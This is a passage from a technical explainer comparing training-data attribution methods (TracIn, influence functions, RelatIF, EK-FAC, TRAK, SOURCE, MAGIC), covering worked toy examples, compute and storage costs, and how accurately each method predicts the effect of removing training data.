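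## In which situations do they give different answers?

TracIn and the influence function differ most clearly on duplicates, examples the model has fitted perfectly, and examples whose effect later training has overwritten. Outliers with large gradients can dominate both scores, and dividing by curvature often makes this worse. Models with one or two parameters are enough to show why this happens.

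### Duplicates

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and its training set is $k$ copies of an example with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. The query is another copy. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, until $\theta$ reaches 1 and the query's loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.

At time $t$ the parameter is still $e^{-t}$ short of 1, so the query and every training copy have the gradient $-e^{-t}$. Each copy supplies $1/k$ of the movement, and TracIn gives it

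$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-2t}\,dt=\frac{1}{2k}$$

Leave-one-out retraining gives a different answer. If there is only one copy, removing it leaves $\theta$ at 0 and the query's loss at 0.5. If there are two or more, the remaining copies still bring $\theta$ to 1, so removing one changes nothing. The influence function gives zero in both cases because all the gradients are zero at $\theta=1$.

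| Copies | TracIn, each copy | Leave-one-out, each copy | Influence function, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With two or more copies, the influence function's estimate of zero is only coincidentally correct. The estimate is zero because the model fits perfectly, regardless of whether there are other copies, so it is also zero when there is just one copy, and in that case it is wrong.

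The table shows why Garima and colleagues call the removal question inferior. With ten copies, the leave-one-out scores add up to zero, although the copies caused the whole fall in the query's loss. TracIn's scores add up to 0.5. The same objection applies to near-copies, which matter more in practice. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, most predictions of large models depend moderately on many training examples acting together, and single examples have a large effect only in the tails of the data.

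For deletion requests, though, the effect of removal is still the right thing to measure. Suppose a person asks a company to remove a photograph from its training set, and a second copy remains. From TracIn's score of 0.25, the company might conclude that deleting the file would undo half of what the model learned from the photograph. The leave-one-out score of zero correctly predicts that the model would behave as before, so the company would know that it has to find the other copy.

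Neither set of scores reliably predicts the effect of deleting several copies. With ten copies, removing nine has no effect, and removing the tenth as well raises the loss by 0.5. TracIn's scores for the first nine sum to a predicted rise of 0.45, while the leave-one-out scores sum to zero even for all ten.

TracIn's answer does match another counterfactual, the Shapley value computed by retraining. If the copies join the training set in a random order, the first lowers the query's loss by 0.5 and the others don't lower it further. Each copy comes first in $1/k$ of the orders, so its average contribution is $1/(2k)$. The match depends on the copies being identical, because any rule that divides the full 0.5 among them and treats identical examples alike must give each one $1/(2k)$.

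TracIn gives two copies of an example the same score only if training uses them at the same time, as it does under gradient flow. Suppose training instead takes a step on one copy and then a step on the other, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step lowers the query's loss by 0.375 and the second lowers it by 0.094. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude for this reason. TracInCP avoids the problem by evaluating both copies at the same checkpoints.

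### Examples the model has fitted

With a single copy, we can follow the scores as training continues. The influence function here is the product of the two gradients, because the curvature is 1.

| Training time | TracIn | Effect of removing the example | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

The influence function falls towards zero while the true effect of removal rises towards 0.5, as with example V in the earlier two-parameter model. TracIn keeps the credit from early training, which here equals the effect of removal because the model has no other source of information about the query. The accounting and counterfactual questions therefore have the same answer, and the influence function estimates it incorrectly.

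In an earlier paper, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd tested whether this happens in larger networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled as airplanes. These classifiers labelled every new zero as an airplane, while classifiers trained without the zeros split new zeros almost evenly between the two classes. The 150 images were therefore responsible for the airplane predictions, and a good score should rank them highly when the query is a new zero.

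Across 30 networks, no method consistently put the zeros in its top five. TracInCP did best, and scores based only on the final model did worse than path-based scores by up to a factor of ten. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. The networks learned the zeros so easily that the zeros' typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, both during training and at the end. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the result a "low-loss penalty". They prove that for common losses with a single output, such as squared error and binary cross-entropy, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to that output. The penalty also affects path-based scores, but these include the early steps, when the zeros still had a high loss.

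This experiment tests whether a score can find a group of examples that together caused a prediction. The low scores may still have been accurate forecasts of the effect of removing one zero, since the network would probably have learned the same thing from the other 149. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that related examples can lower one another's losses. A low final gradient can therefore mean either that an example is redundant or that the model learned something from it that it couldn't have learned from any other example, and the final gradient alone can't distinguish these cases.

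### Examples that later training overwrites

Developers often train a model in stages, for example by pretraining it on a large general dataset and then fine-tuning it on a smaller one. Fine-tuning can erase some of what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose we pretrain the one-parameter model on an example P with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1. We then fine-tune it on an example F with loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which pulls $\theta$ back towards 0. The query is a copy of P. The table shows the scores for P after different amounts of fine-tuning.

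| Fine-tuning time | Query's loss | TracIn for P | Effect of removing P | Influence function for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

P has almost no effect on the final model, because without pretraining $\theta$ would have stayed at 0, very close to where fine-tuning leaves it. TracIn still gives P a score of 0.5 because it measures how much P lowered the query's loss at the time. It counts the later forgetting as a negative score for F, which reaches −0.49. The two scores correctly add up to the net change in the query's loss, but 0.5 greatly overestimates the effect of removing P.

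The influence function moves in the opposite direction to the true effect. As Bae and colleagues point out, when it is computed on both examples together, it assumes that the final model is optimal for the combined data. But the model has forgotten P, so P's loss and gradient are large again, and the large gradient makes P's estimated influence strong. The influence function also gives F a score close to zero because the model now fits F, although removing F would lower the query's loss by 0.49.

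An influence function depends only on the final parameters and the set of training examples, so its scores don't reflect when training used each example. Two runs that used the same data in different orders and ended at the same parameters would get identical scores. More accurate gradients or a more accurate inverse Hessian wouldn't change this.

TracIn uses the order of training, but TracInCP can lose that information. P and the query both have large gradients at the fine-tuning checkpoints, so the standard formula adds to P's score there, even though fine-tuning never used P. A developer can prevent this by scoring each example only at checkpoints from the training stage that used it.

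The credit TracIn assigns to an example for early training steps can still reasonably estimate the effect of removing that example if pretraining changed the model mainly in directions where the loss is flat during fine-tuning. Changes in those directions last longer.

### Outliers with large gradients

A dot product of two gradients can be large because they point in similar directions or because one of them is very long. Poorly fitted examples, which are often mislabelled or unusual, tend to have long gradients, so they can rank highly for many unrelated queries under both TracIn and influence functions.

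In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured the problem for influence functions by finding the strongest proponent of each of 10,000 test images. For a logistic regression on MNIST, only 2,704 different training images appeared, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 2,279 and 0.43. In another test, a network correctly classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, but the top proponents were Russian surnames that it had mistaken for Japanese, such as Bakai and Jugai.

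Dividing by curvature can make outliers more dominant. The loss curves sharply in directions that affect the outputs for many training examples, but an unusual example may depend on a direction that few others use. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains that an outlier's gradient can point in a direction with almost no curvature, where the inverse Hessian magnifies it. The inverse Hessian shrinks the gradients of typical examples because they point in directions of high curvature.

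For example, suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.2). A typical example has the gradient (1, 0) and an outlier has (0, 2). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 1 and 0.4, so Grad-Dot ranks the typical example higher. The influence function gives 0.1 and 4, leaving out the factor $1/N$, so the outlier scores 40 times as high. Adding damping of 1 to the curvature cuts this ratio to 4. If the outlier's gradient had been (2, 0), in the high-curvature direction, dividing by curvature would not have changed the ratio between the two scores.

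### What normalisation changes

Normalised scores try to remove the effect of size. Barshan and colleagues ask which training example would change the query's loss most if we could reweight it only until the model had changed by a fixed amount. Limiting the change in parameters gives one version of their score, $\theta$-RelatIF, and limiting the expected squared change in loss gives another, $\ell$-RelatIF:

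$$\theta\text{-RelatIF}=\frac{\mathrm{IF}(z,q)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert},\qquad \ell\text{-RelatIF}=\frac{\mathrm{IF}(z,q)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{IF}(z,z)}}$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd instead replace every gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction, which they call renormalisation. It is cheaper than RelatIF because it doesn't need an inverse-Hessian product for every training example, and it also works for path-based scores. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

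$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,q)=\sum_j \eta_j\cos\big(\nabla L(z,\theta_j),\,\nabla L(q,\theta_j)\big)$$

With one checkpoint, this is the cosine of the two gradients, called Grad-Cos. The normalisations remove different things, as the two examples above show. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Score | Typical example | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 1 | 0.4 |
| Influence function | 0.1 | 4 |
| Renormalised influence function | 0.1 | 2 |
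| $\ell$-RelatIF | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| $\theta$-RelatIF | 1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Renormalising the influence function removes the effect of the outlier's gradient length, but the inverse Hessian still magnifies the gradient along the flat direction, so the outlier ranks first again. $\theta$-RelatIF removes both effects because it divides by the length of the parameter change, which already includes the inverse Hessian's magnification. $\ell$-RelatIF removes only part of the magnification.

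In the tests by Barshan and colleagues, $\theta$-RelatIF chose 8,582 different top proponents on MNIST and 8,264 on CIFAR-10, with average probabilities above 0.9. For the surname Vasyukov, it returned surnames with the same ending, such as Gasyukov. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) similarly found that Grad-Cos returned images resembling the query, while influence functions often returned outliers. These examples are easier to interpret, but they did not necessarily have more influence on the prediction.

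Barshan and colleagues also checked the effect of removal directly. For each of 100 MNIST queries, they removed the top proponent under each method and retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed.

| Proponent chosen by | Rise in query's loss | Size of parameter change | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| $\theta$-RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
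| $\ell$-RelatIF | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The examples chosen by the influence function had the largest average effect on the query, so their high ranking wasn't simply a mistake. They also changed the rest of the model about ten times as much as RelatIF's choices did. Normalisation reduced the effect on the query by about a fifth and made the explanation much more specific, although with standard errors between 0.002 and 0.003, the reduction could be smaller or larger. Barshan and colleagues suggest that high-loss outliers are useful for debugging a model but unconvincing as explanations for its users.

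Renormalisation improved every method in the experiment with handwritten zeros, by a factor of up to 25. That test suits direction-based scores particularly well, because the training zeros and the query look alike and differ sharply from the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients do have large effects on a model, but they object to scores that depend almost entirely on gradient size.

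GAS, like the cosine score that Xia and colleagues use to select data, doesn't estimate changes in loss, so it answers neither the accounting question nor the counterfactual one. In the model trained on $k$ copies, every copy has a cosine of 1 with the query throughout training, so each gets the same score for $k=1$ and $k=10$. At equal learning rates, GAS also gives a checkpoint where the gradients have nearly vanished as much weight as one where the loss was falling quickly.

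Cosine scores also can't find mislabelled examples through self-influence. Every nonzero gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, so all the training examples tie. $\ell$-RelatIF avoids this because each example's score on itself is the square root of its ordinary self-influence, and taking the square root doesn't change the ranking.

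## What does each method cost in time, memory and access?

Path-based scores avoid the inverse Hessian, but they don't always take less compute than influence functions. They can take less when the influence function relies on an iterative solver that needs thousands of steps for each query. With a modern approximation, though, an influence function takes about three passes over the training data for a first query (a pass means computing a gradient for every training example), while TracInCP takes one pass for each checkpoint. The comparison also depends on the number of queries and on what the developer saved during training.

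### Working without the full Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Koh and Liang's convolutional network had 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian has 6.8 million entries and takes up 27 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry. A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which would take up 40 petabytes. Inverting a Hessian directly takes roughly $p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters. For the larger model, that is $10^{24}$ operations, or about 30 years at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

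Computing an influence score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, which iterative solvers compute using Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move slightly in direction $v$. Software can compute it without forming $H$, using time and memory proportional to the number of parameters.

The Hessian is symmetric, so we can apply its inverse to the query's gradient once and then take the dot product of the result with every training gradient. Ten queries against a million training examples need only ten inverse-Hessian products. We still have to compute a million training gradients, and Wang and colleagues note in their comparison of inverse-Hessian algorithms that these can make up a large part of the computation. Self-influence loses the advantage because every training example is its own query, so an iterative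 solver would have to run a million times.

### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA both find the vector $x$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 x^\top(H+\lambda I)x - x^\top v$$

Conjugate gradients finds $x=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ by minimizing a quadratic function, choosing each step so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. This works well with exact Hessian-vector products but poorly with the noisy ones computed from small batches, so each iteration normally has to go through the whole training set.

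LiSSA tolerates noise better. It takes plain gradient steps on the same function, with a new random batch each time:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\alpha(H_j+\lambda I)x_j+\alpha v$$

Here $H_j$ is the Hessian on the batch and $\alpha$ is the step size. The full version averages several such runs to reduce the noise.

LiSSA converges slowly when the curvatures in a network span a wide range. Suppose they run from 100 down to nearly zero and the damping is 0.001. The step size has to stay below about 0.01, or the iteration could become unstable in the steepest direction. In the flattest direction, each iteration then closes only 0.001% of the remaining distance to the answer. After 5,000 iterations, the number in Koh and Liang's implementation, $x$ has about 5% of its correct size in that direction. Getting to 99% would take about 460,000 iterations. For conjugate gradients, a standard bound gives about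 840 iterations for an error of 1%, but each iteration requires a full pass through the data.

The step size is also hard to choose. Wang and colleagues tried values from 1 down to 0.00001 on four datasets. LiSSA's LDS was very sensitive to the step size, and the best value was 1 on one dataset, 0.1 on two and 0.01 on the fourth.

### Arnoldi iteration

Arnoldi iteration finds the directions in which the loss curves most once and reuses them for every query. Schioppa et al. proposed it for influence functions in 2022. The algorithm starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, removing from each new vector its components along the earlier ones. After $m$ steps, the Hessian restricted to the span of these vectors is an $m\times m$ matrix, and its most extreme eigenvalues are close to those of the full Hessian. We keep the largest eigenvalues, express each gradient by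 its components along the corresponding eigenvectors, and divide each component by its eigenvalue.

With 100 million parameters, 200 of these vectors take 80 gigabytes. The reduced gradients are small enough to store, so new queries take little compute. But the method discards the flat directions, and the earlier experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed that this can lower the LDS substantially.

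### EK-FAC

EK-FAC uses the structure of a network's layers to approximate the whole inverse. In a fully connected layer, let $a$ be the input activations for an example and $s$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights consists of every product of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $s$. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore an average of Kronecker products, which contain every product of an entry from one matrix with an entry from another. The older K-FAC method replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

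$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

(For this matrix, the method computes $s$ with labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the true labels.)

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries and would take 1.1 petabytes of memory. The factors $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million entries and take 134 megabytes. Their eigenvectors also give the eigenvectors of the approximate block, so we only have to decompose two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

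The "E" in EK-FAC stands for an eigenvalue correction. Suppose a layer has one weight and we have two examples, the first with $a=1$ and $s=2$ and the second with $a=3$ and $s=0$. The true average of $a^2s^2$ is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ (5) by the average of $s^2$ (2) and gets 10. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct value of 2 here. In larger layers, the eigenvectors can still be wrong.

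This procedure takes one pass to estimate $A$ and $S$ and a second to measure the corrected eigenvalues. To apply the inverse, we rotate a gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates, divide by the eigenvalues plus the damping, and rotate back. For the layer above, storing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues takes 201 megabytes, or three numbers per weight, and they can be reused for every query.

EK-FAC ignores correlations between layers and treats $a$ and $s$ as independent when it chooses the eigenvectors. Convolutional layers need two further assumptions about how values at different positions in an image are related. Running EK-FAC for longer doesn't remove the errors these approximations cause, whereas LiSSA converges to the right answer if it runs long enough.

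Wang and colleagues combine EK-FAC and LiSSA in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it with LiSSA-style steps, each multiplied by the EK-FAC inverse so that flat directions converge nearly as fast as steep ones. In their comparison of solvers, a step size of 0.01 worked best on all four datasets.

ASTRA adds 200 to 300 iterations per query, which matters less when the training set is large. On a subset of MNIST with 6,144 training images, 200 batches of 256 images amount to about eight passes through the data. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 4,656 text sequences, 300 batches of 16 amount to about one pass. With a million training examples, the extra iterations would be a small part of a full search.

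### Projecting the gradients

Another option is to shrink the gradients first. Multiplying two vectors by the same suitably scaled random matrix approximately preserves their dot product. With 4,096 output dimensions, the typical error is about 1/64, or 1.6%, of the product of the vectors' lengths. This error is negligible when two gradients point in similar directions, but when their cosine is 0.01, it can be larger than the dot product itself.

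TRAK combines projection with a curvature correction. Park and colleagues treat the trained network as linear in its parameters, so that gradients of its output play the role of input features in a logistic regression. For logistic regression there is a standard estimate of the effect of leaving out example $i$ on the model's output for a query. Apart from a correction in the denominator, it is

$$x_q^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i\,(1-p_i)$$

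where the rows of $X$ are the training examples' features, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. In TRAK the features are projected gradients, so with 4,096 dimensions the matrix to invert takes only 67 megabytes. Bae and colleagues point out that TRAK has an advantage when there are many queries, because it stores the projected training gradients, whereas their EK-FAC method computes the gradients again.

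Inverting a projected matrix isn't the same as projecting the inverse, so the result depends on the number of projection dimensions. More dimensions aren't always better. Wang and colleagues tried eight settings from 128 to 20,480 dimensions for a classifier trained on part of CIFAR-10, and TRAK did best with 512.

The projection itself can take a lot of memory and computation. A dense random matrix that reduces 100 million numbers to 4,096 has $4\times10^{11}$ entries and would take up 1.6 terabytes. Applying it to one gradient takes one multiplication per entry, whereas computing the gradient takes only about $3\times10^8$ multiplications if the network uses each weight once per example.

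LoGra reduces the memory and computation this takes by using the same layer structure as EK-FAC. It projects $a$ and $s$ separately, then multiplies each entry of one result by each entry of the other. If we reduce each vector from 4,096 numbers to 64, the layer's gradient shrinks to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have about 524,000 entries, compared with 69 billion for a dense projection of the same layer. They are smaller because LoGra restricts the kinds of projection allowed. Wang and colleagues caution that reducing gradients in this way can discard directions of low curvature.

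TrackStar, a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its pretraining data, also uses projected gradients with a curvature correction. It rescales the gradients with the optimiser's running average of squared gradients and normalises the results to length 1, so its scores don't estimate changes in loss.

### The cost of TracInCP

TracInCP requires one gradient per training example at each checkpoint, and no curvature. A million examples and six checkpoints therefore require six million gradients. Most training software sums the gradients in a batch, because an update needs only their average. Attribution methods usually need each example's gradient separately, which can make a pass over the data slower than an epoch of training.

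Saving six checkpoints of a model with 100 million parameters takes 2.4 gigabytes, but saving the gradients of one million training examples at all six checkpoints would take 2.4 petabytes. A developer can instead recompute the gradients for each new query, or project them to fewer dimensions and store the results. Gradients projected to 4,096 dimensions take 16 gigabytes per checkpoint, or about 98 gigabytes in total.

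The last-layer shortcut reduces both computation and storage. Because a fully connected layer's gradient is made of products of entries of $a$ and $s$, the dot product of two such gradients simplifies to

$$(a\cdot a')\,(s\cdot s')$$

For a classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the last layer's gradient has about 2 million entries, but we can compute the dot product of two examples' gradients exactly from 3,048 numbers per example. With cross-entropy loss, $s$ is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so we don't need a backward pass. Scores computed this way ignore every other layer, which can bias them. Influence functions can use the same shortcut, so a fair comparison would restrict both methods to the last layer.

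### Are path-based scores cheaper?

The table shows how many passes over the training data each method makes if it recomputes the gradients. EK-FAC needs two passes to set up and one to score the training examples.

| Task | EK-FAC influence function | TracInCP, one checkpoint | TracInCP, six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Ten queries scored together | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Ten queries at different times | 12 | 10 | 60 |

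With six checkpoints, TracInCP takes twice as many passes for the first query, and the ratio approaches six as more queries arrive separately. With one or two checkpoints and a single batch of queries, it takes fewer passes. But if the only checkpoint is the one at the end of training, TracInCP becomes Grad-Dot, which doesn't use any information about the training path.

Passes are only a rough measure of compute because they leave out EK-FAC's matrix decompositions and the work of applying its inverse, which can be significant for wide layers. TracInCP is also simpler to implement and has no damping to choose. It can easily need less compute than LiSSA or conjugate gradients. It also makes self-influence easier to compute, since an example's score at each checkpoint is the squared length of its gradient multiplied by the learning rate, and only a running total has to be stored.

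### SOURCE and exact unrolling

Following the training path more accurately takes even more compute. SOURCE, which approximates the unrolled derivative in segments, needs both EK-FAC's factors and the training gradients at every checkpoint. Bae and colleagues therefore estimate that it takes $C$ times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function, where $C$ is the number of checkpoints. With the six they use, the count above rises from 3 passes to 18. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first, so its compute grows with the number of segments instead, and three segments need 9 passes. A developer who wants scores for only one stage of training can also skip the training gradients from the other stages.

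Exact unrolling needs the state of the model at every training step. In one experiment, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* fine-tunes a language model with 92 million parameters for 256 steps, using a version of Adam. The parameters and the optimiser's two running averages take 1.1 gigabytes per step, or 283 gigabytes for the whole run. Saving the model's 14,000 pretraining steps the same way would take about 15 terabytes. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

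MAGIC reduces storage by recomputing states. For a run of 256 steps, we could save every sixteenth state, then work backwards, rebuilding 16 states at a time. This requires about 32 states in memory instead of 256, but we have to run the training steps again. The REPLAY algorithm that MAGIC uses does this on several levels, so its memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ilyas and Engstrom report that each calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model. They applied MAGIC to Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, although they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

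### Why MAGIC pays for each query

Influence functions can reuse the same inverse Hessian for every query, but MAGIC must repeat its backward calculation for each one because that calculation starts from the query's gradient.

Working backwards from each query is better when there are fewer queries than training examples, which is usually the case. The alternative is to work forwards, computing how each training example's weight affects the final parameters, then multiplying the results by each query's gradient. This avoids a new backward calculation for each query but requires a separate forward calculation for every training example. For a classifier with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, storing the results would also take 2 terabytes.

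With enough queries, even leave-one-out retraining becomes competitive with MAGIC in compute. The fine-tuning experiment above used 2,048 training examples. At that size, scoring 500 queries with MAGIC takes as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while leave-one-out retraining takes 2,049 runs regardless of the number of queries.

### Sharing calculations between queries

Sketched metadifferentiation, published in September 2026, reduces the number of backward calculations, or replays. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of the two queries' scores for each training example.

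Suppose there are two training examples, and the true scores are (1, 2) for the first query and (3, −1) for the second. One replay on the sum of the query gradients gives the combined scores, (4, 1). To divide these between the queries, the method uses one forward calculation through training to find how the final parameters would move if each training example's weight changed in proportion to its combined score. Multiplying that movement by each query's gradient shows how closely that query's scores align with the combined scores. The method then estimates each query's scores as a multiple of (4, 1).

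| Query | True scores | Estimate from one replay |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1.41, 0.35) |
| Second | (3, −1) | (2.59, 0.65) |

The estimates rank the training examples in the wrong order for the first query and give the second example the wrong sign for the second query. If the true scores had been (1, 2) and (2, 4), one replay would have recovered both pairs exactly. The method therefore works best when many queries depend on the training data in similar ways.

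The paper gives two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE chooses them to minimise the total squared error in the scores, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL chooses them to achieve a high LDS, so every query has about equal importance. The difference matters because some queries are far more sensitive to the training data than others. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the most sensitive quarter accounted for over 99% of the total squared size of the scores. Gradient length ranked the queries by sensitivity almost perfectly, so a developer can check for this imbalance before running any replays.

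The next table gives the average LDS for 500 queries, measured by removing 1% of the training data.

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying 50 individual queries | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The method in the first row also estimates the other 450 queries from the 50 replays. SPELL makes better use of the same number of replays, but with a fifth of MAGIC's replays it reaches only about half of MAGIC's LDS. Each replay is paired with a forward calculation through training, so using a fifth of the replays saves less than four-fifths of the time, although the abstract describes the methods as running at "no extra cost" on existing software. The paper gives no running times. A developer who cares about only a few dozen queries would do better to run MAGIC on each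 of them.

### Access and storage

Every method here needs the training data, and the path-based ones also need records that the developer saved during training. A person who downloads a finished model often gets only its final parameters, which rules out SOURCE, MAGIC and TracInCP with earlier checkpoints. Wei and colleagues study this setting. In the table, $C$ is the number of checkpoints.

| Method | Setup | Main memory or storage | Each new query | Access to training |
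|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | None | A few vectors the size of the model | Up to hundreds of trips through the data, then one pass | Final model |
| LiSSA | None | A few vectors the size of the model | Thousands of batches, then one pass | Final model |
| Arnoldi | Many Hessian-vector products, then one pass | Up to hundreds of vectors the size of the model, plus reduced gradients | One gradient and a search of stored gradients | Final model |
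| EK-FAC | Two passes | About three numbers per weight in a square layer | One pass | Final model |
| ASTRA | Two passes | As for EK-FAC | 200–300 batches, then one pass | Final model |
| TRAK | One pass per model | Projected gradients for each model | One gradient per model and a search | One or more trained models |
| TracInCP, recomputed | None | $C$ checkpoints | $C$ passes | Checkpoints and learning rates |
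| TracInCP, projected | $C$ passes | Projected gradients for each checkpoint | $C$ gradients and a search | Checkpoints and learning rates |
| SOURCE | $2C$ passes | EK-FAC factors for each checkpoint | $C$ passes | Checkpoints, learning rates and step counts |
| Exact unrolling | None | Every training state | One backward calculation through training | Full training record |
| MAGIC | None | A few training states at a time | 3–5 times the cost of training | Full record of a repeatable, smooth run |
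| SPELL or MAGE | None | As for MAGIC, plus the estimated scores | One replay and one forward calculation for each combination of queries | As for MAGIC |

MAGIC has the strictest requirements, since it needs a training run that the developer can repeat exactly and that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. For a model already trained in the usual way, the developer may have to change the training procedure and retrain, and the scores would then apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

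### Measured running times

Published running times are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware, the software and how many models each method averages over. In 2023, Park and colleagues timed several methods on a single A100 data-centre GPU, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and BERT language models trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK was about as fast as TracIn and several versions of influence functions, and 100 to 1,000 times faster than datamodels, a method that trains many models on random subsets of the data. In these tests, TracIn was not clearly faster than a method that includes a curvature correction.

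Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC in 2025, also on CIFAR-10 with one A100. For a single query, they describe TRAK and EK-FAC as 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. They give a time of 15 minutes, but it isn't clear whether this is for training the model or attributing the query. If it is the attribution time, TRAK and EK-FAC took 5 to 25 hours.

MAGIC needs less computation for a small number of queries, even though it has to go back through the whole training run, because a small classifier trains quickly. TRAK and EK-FAC have to process the full training set before they can answer one query, and TRAK repeats this for each model it averages over. Their total computation then stays roughly constant as queries are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries. On these figures, MAGIC would lose its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

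## How well does each predict the effect of removing data?

Influence functions usually predict the effect of removing data better than TracIn when a network has trained almost to convergence, but TracIn can do better when training stops early. Neither is very accurate. For a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the LDS is 0.30 for influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn. SOURCE and MAGIC follow the training run more closely and do much better, but researchers have tested them differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

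### Testing one example at a time

The early tests removed one example at a time. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network suggested that influence functions could work even without a convex loss. But in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates, though fairly accurate for shallow networks, were often wrong for deeper ones, and that good estimates sometimes depended on training with weight decay.

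Several replies attributed these results to flaws in the tests. In the SOURCE paper, Bae and colleagues point out that both teams measured the effect of removing an example by training the already trained network further without it. If the network hasn't converged, the extra training changes the query's loss no matter which example is removed. The lower correlation in deeper networks could therefore mean that the scores are less accurate there, or only that those networks were further from convergence when the test began.

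Retraining from scratch avoids this problem but adds noise. Averaging the leave-one-out effect over many runs with different random choices can reduce the noise, but even these averages can be unreliable. Nguyen, Seo and Oh observed in 2023 that retraining noise often hides the effect of a single example.

A rough calculation shows how much the noise matters. Suppose the effect of removing one example on the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.001 across examples, while identical training runs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even a perfect method would then have a correlation with the measured effects of only about

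$$\frac{0.001}{\sqrt{0.001^2+0.01^2}}\approx 0.10$$

Averaging 100 runs per example raises this ceiling to 0.71. The effect of removing a random half of a 6,000-example training set is much easier to measure. If the effects of individual examples are additive, their total has a standard deviation of about 0.039 across subsets, and one run per subset gives a ceiling of 0.97.

The experiments in the SOURCE paper fit this explanation. Every method's LDS dropped sharply when the subsets left out only one example, although a linear approximation should be most accurate for the smallest change. For linear and logistic regression, Bae and colleagues could compute the optimum directly, so retraining added no noise. In these models, the LDS of influence functions rose as the researchers removed fewer examples, and it was still high when they removed just one.

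### Removing half the data

Park and colleagues compared both families using the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in their 2023 TRAK paper. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on BERT language models, TRAK predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn and several versions of influence functions did. But TRAK averages over many trained models, and later results suggest that much of its advantage comes from this averaging.

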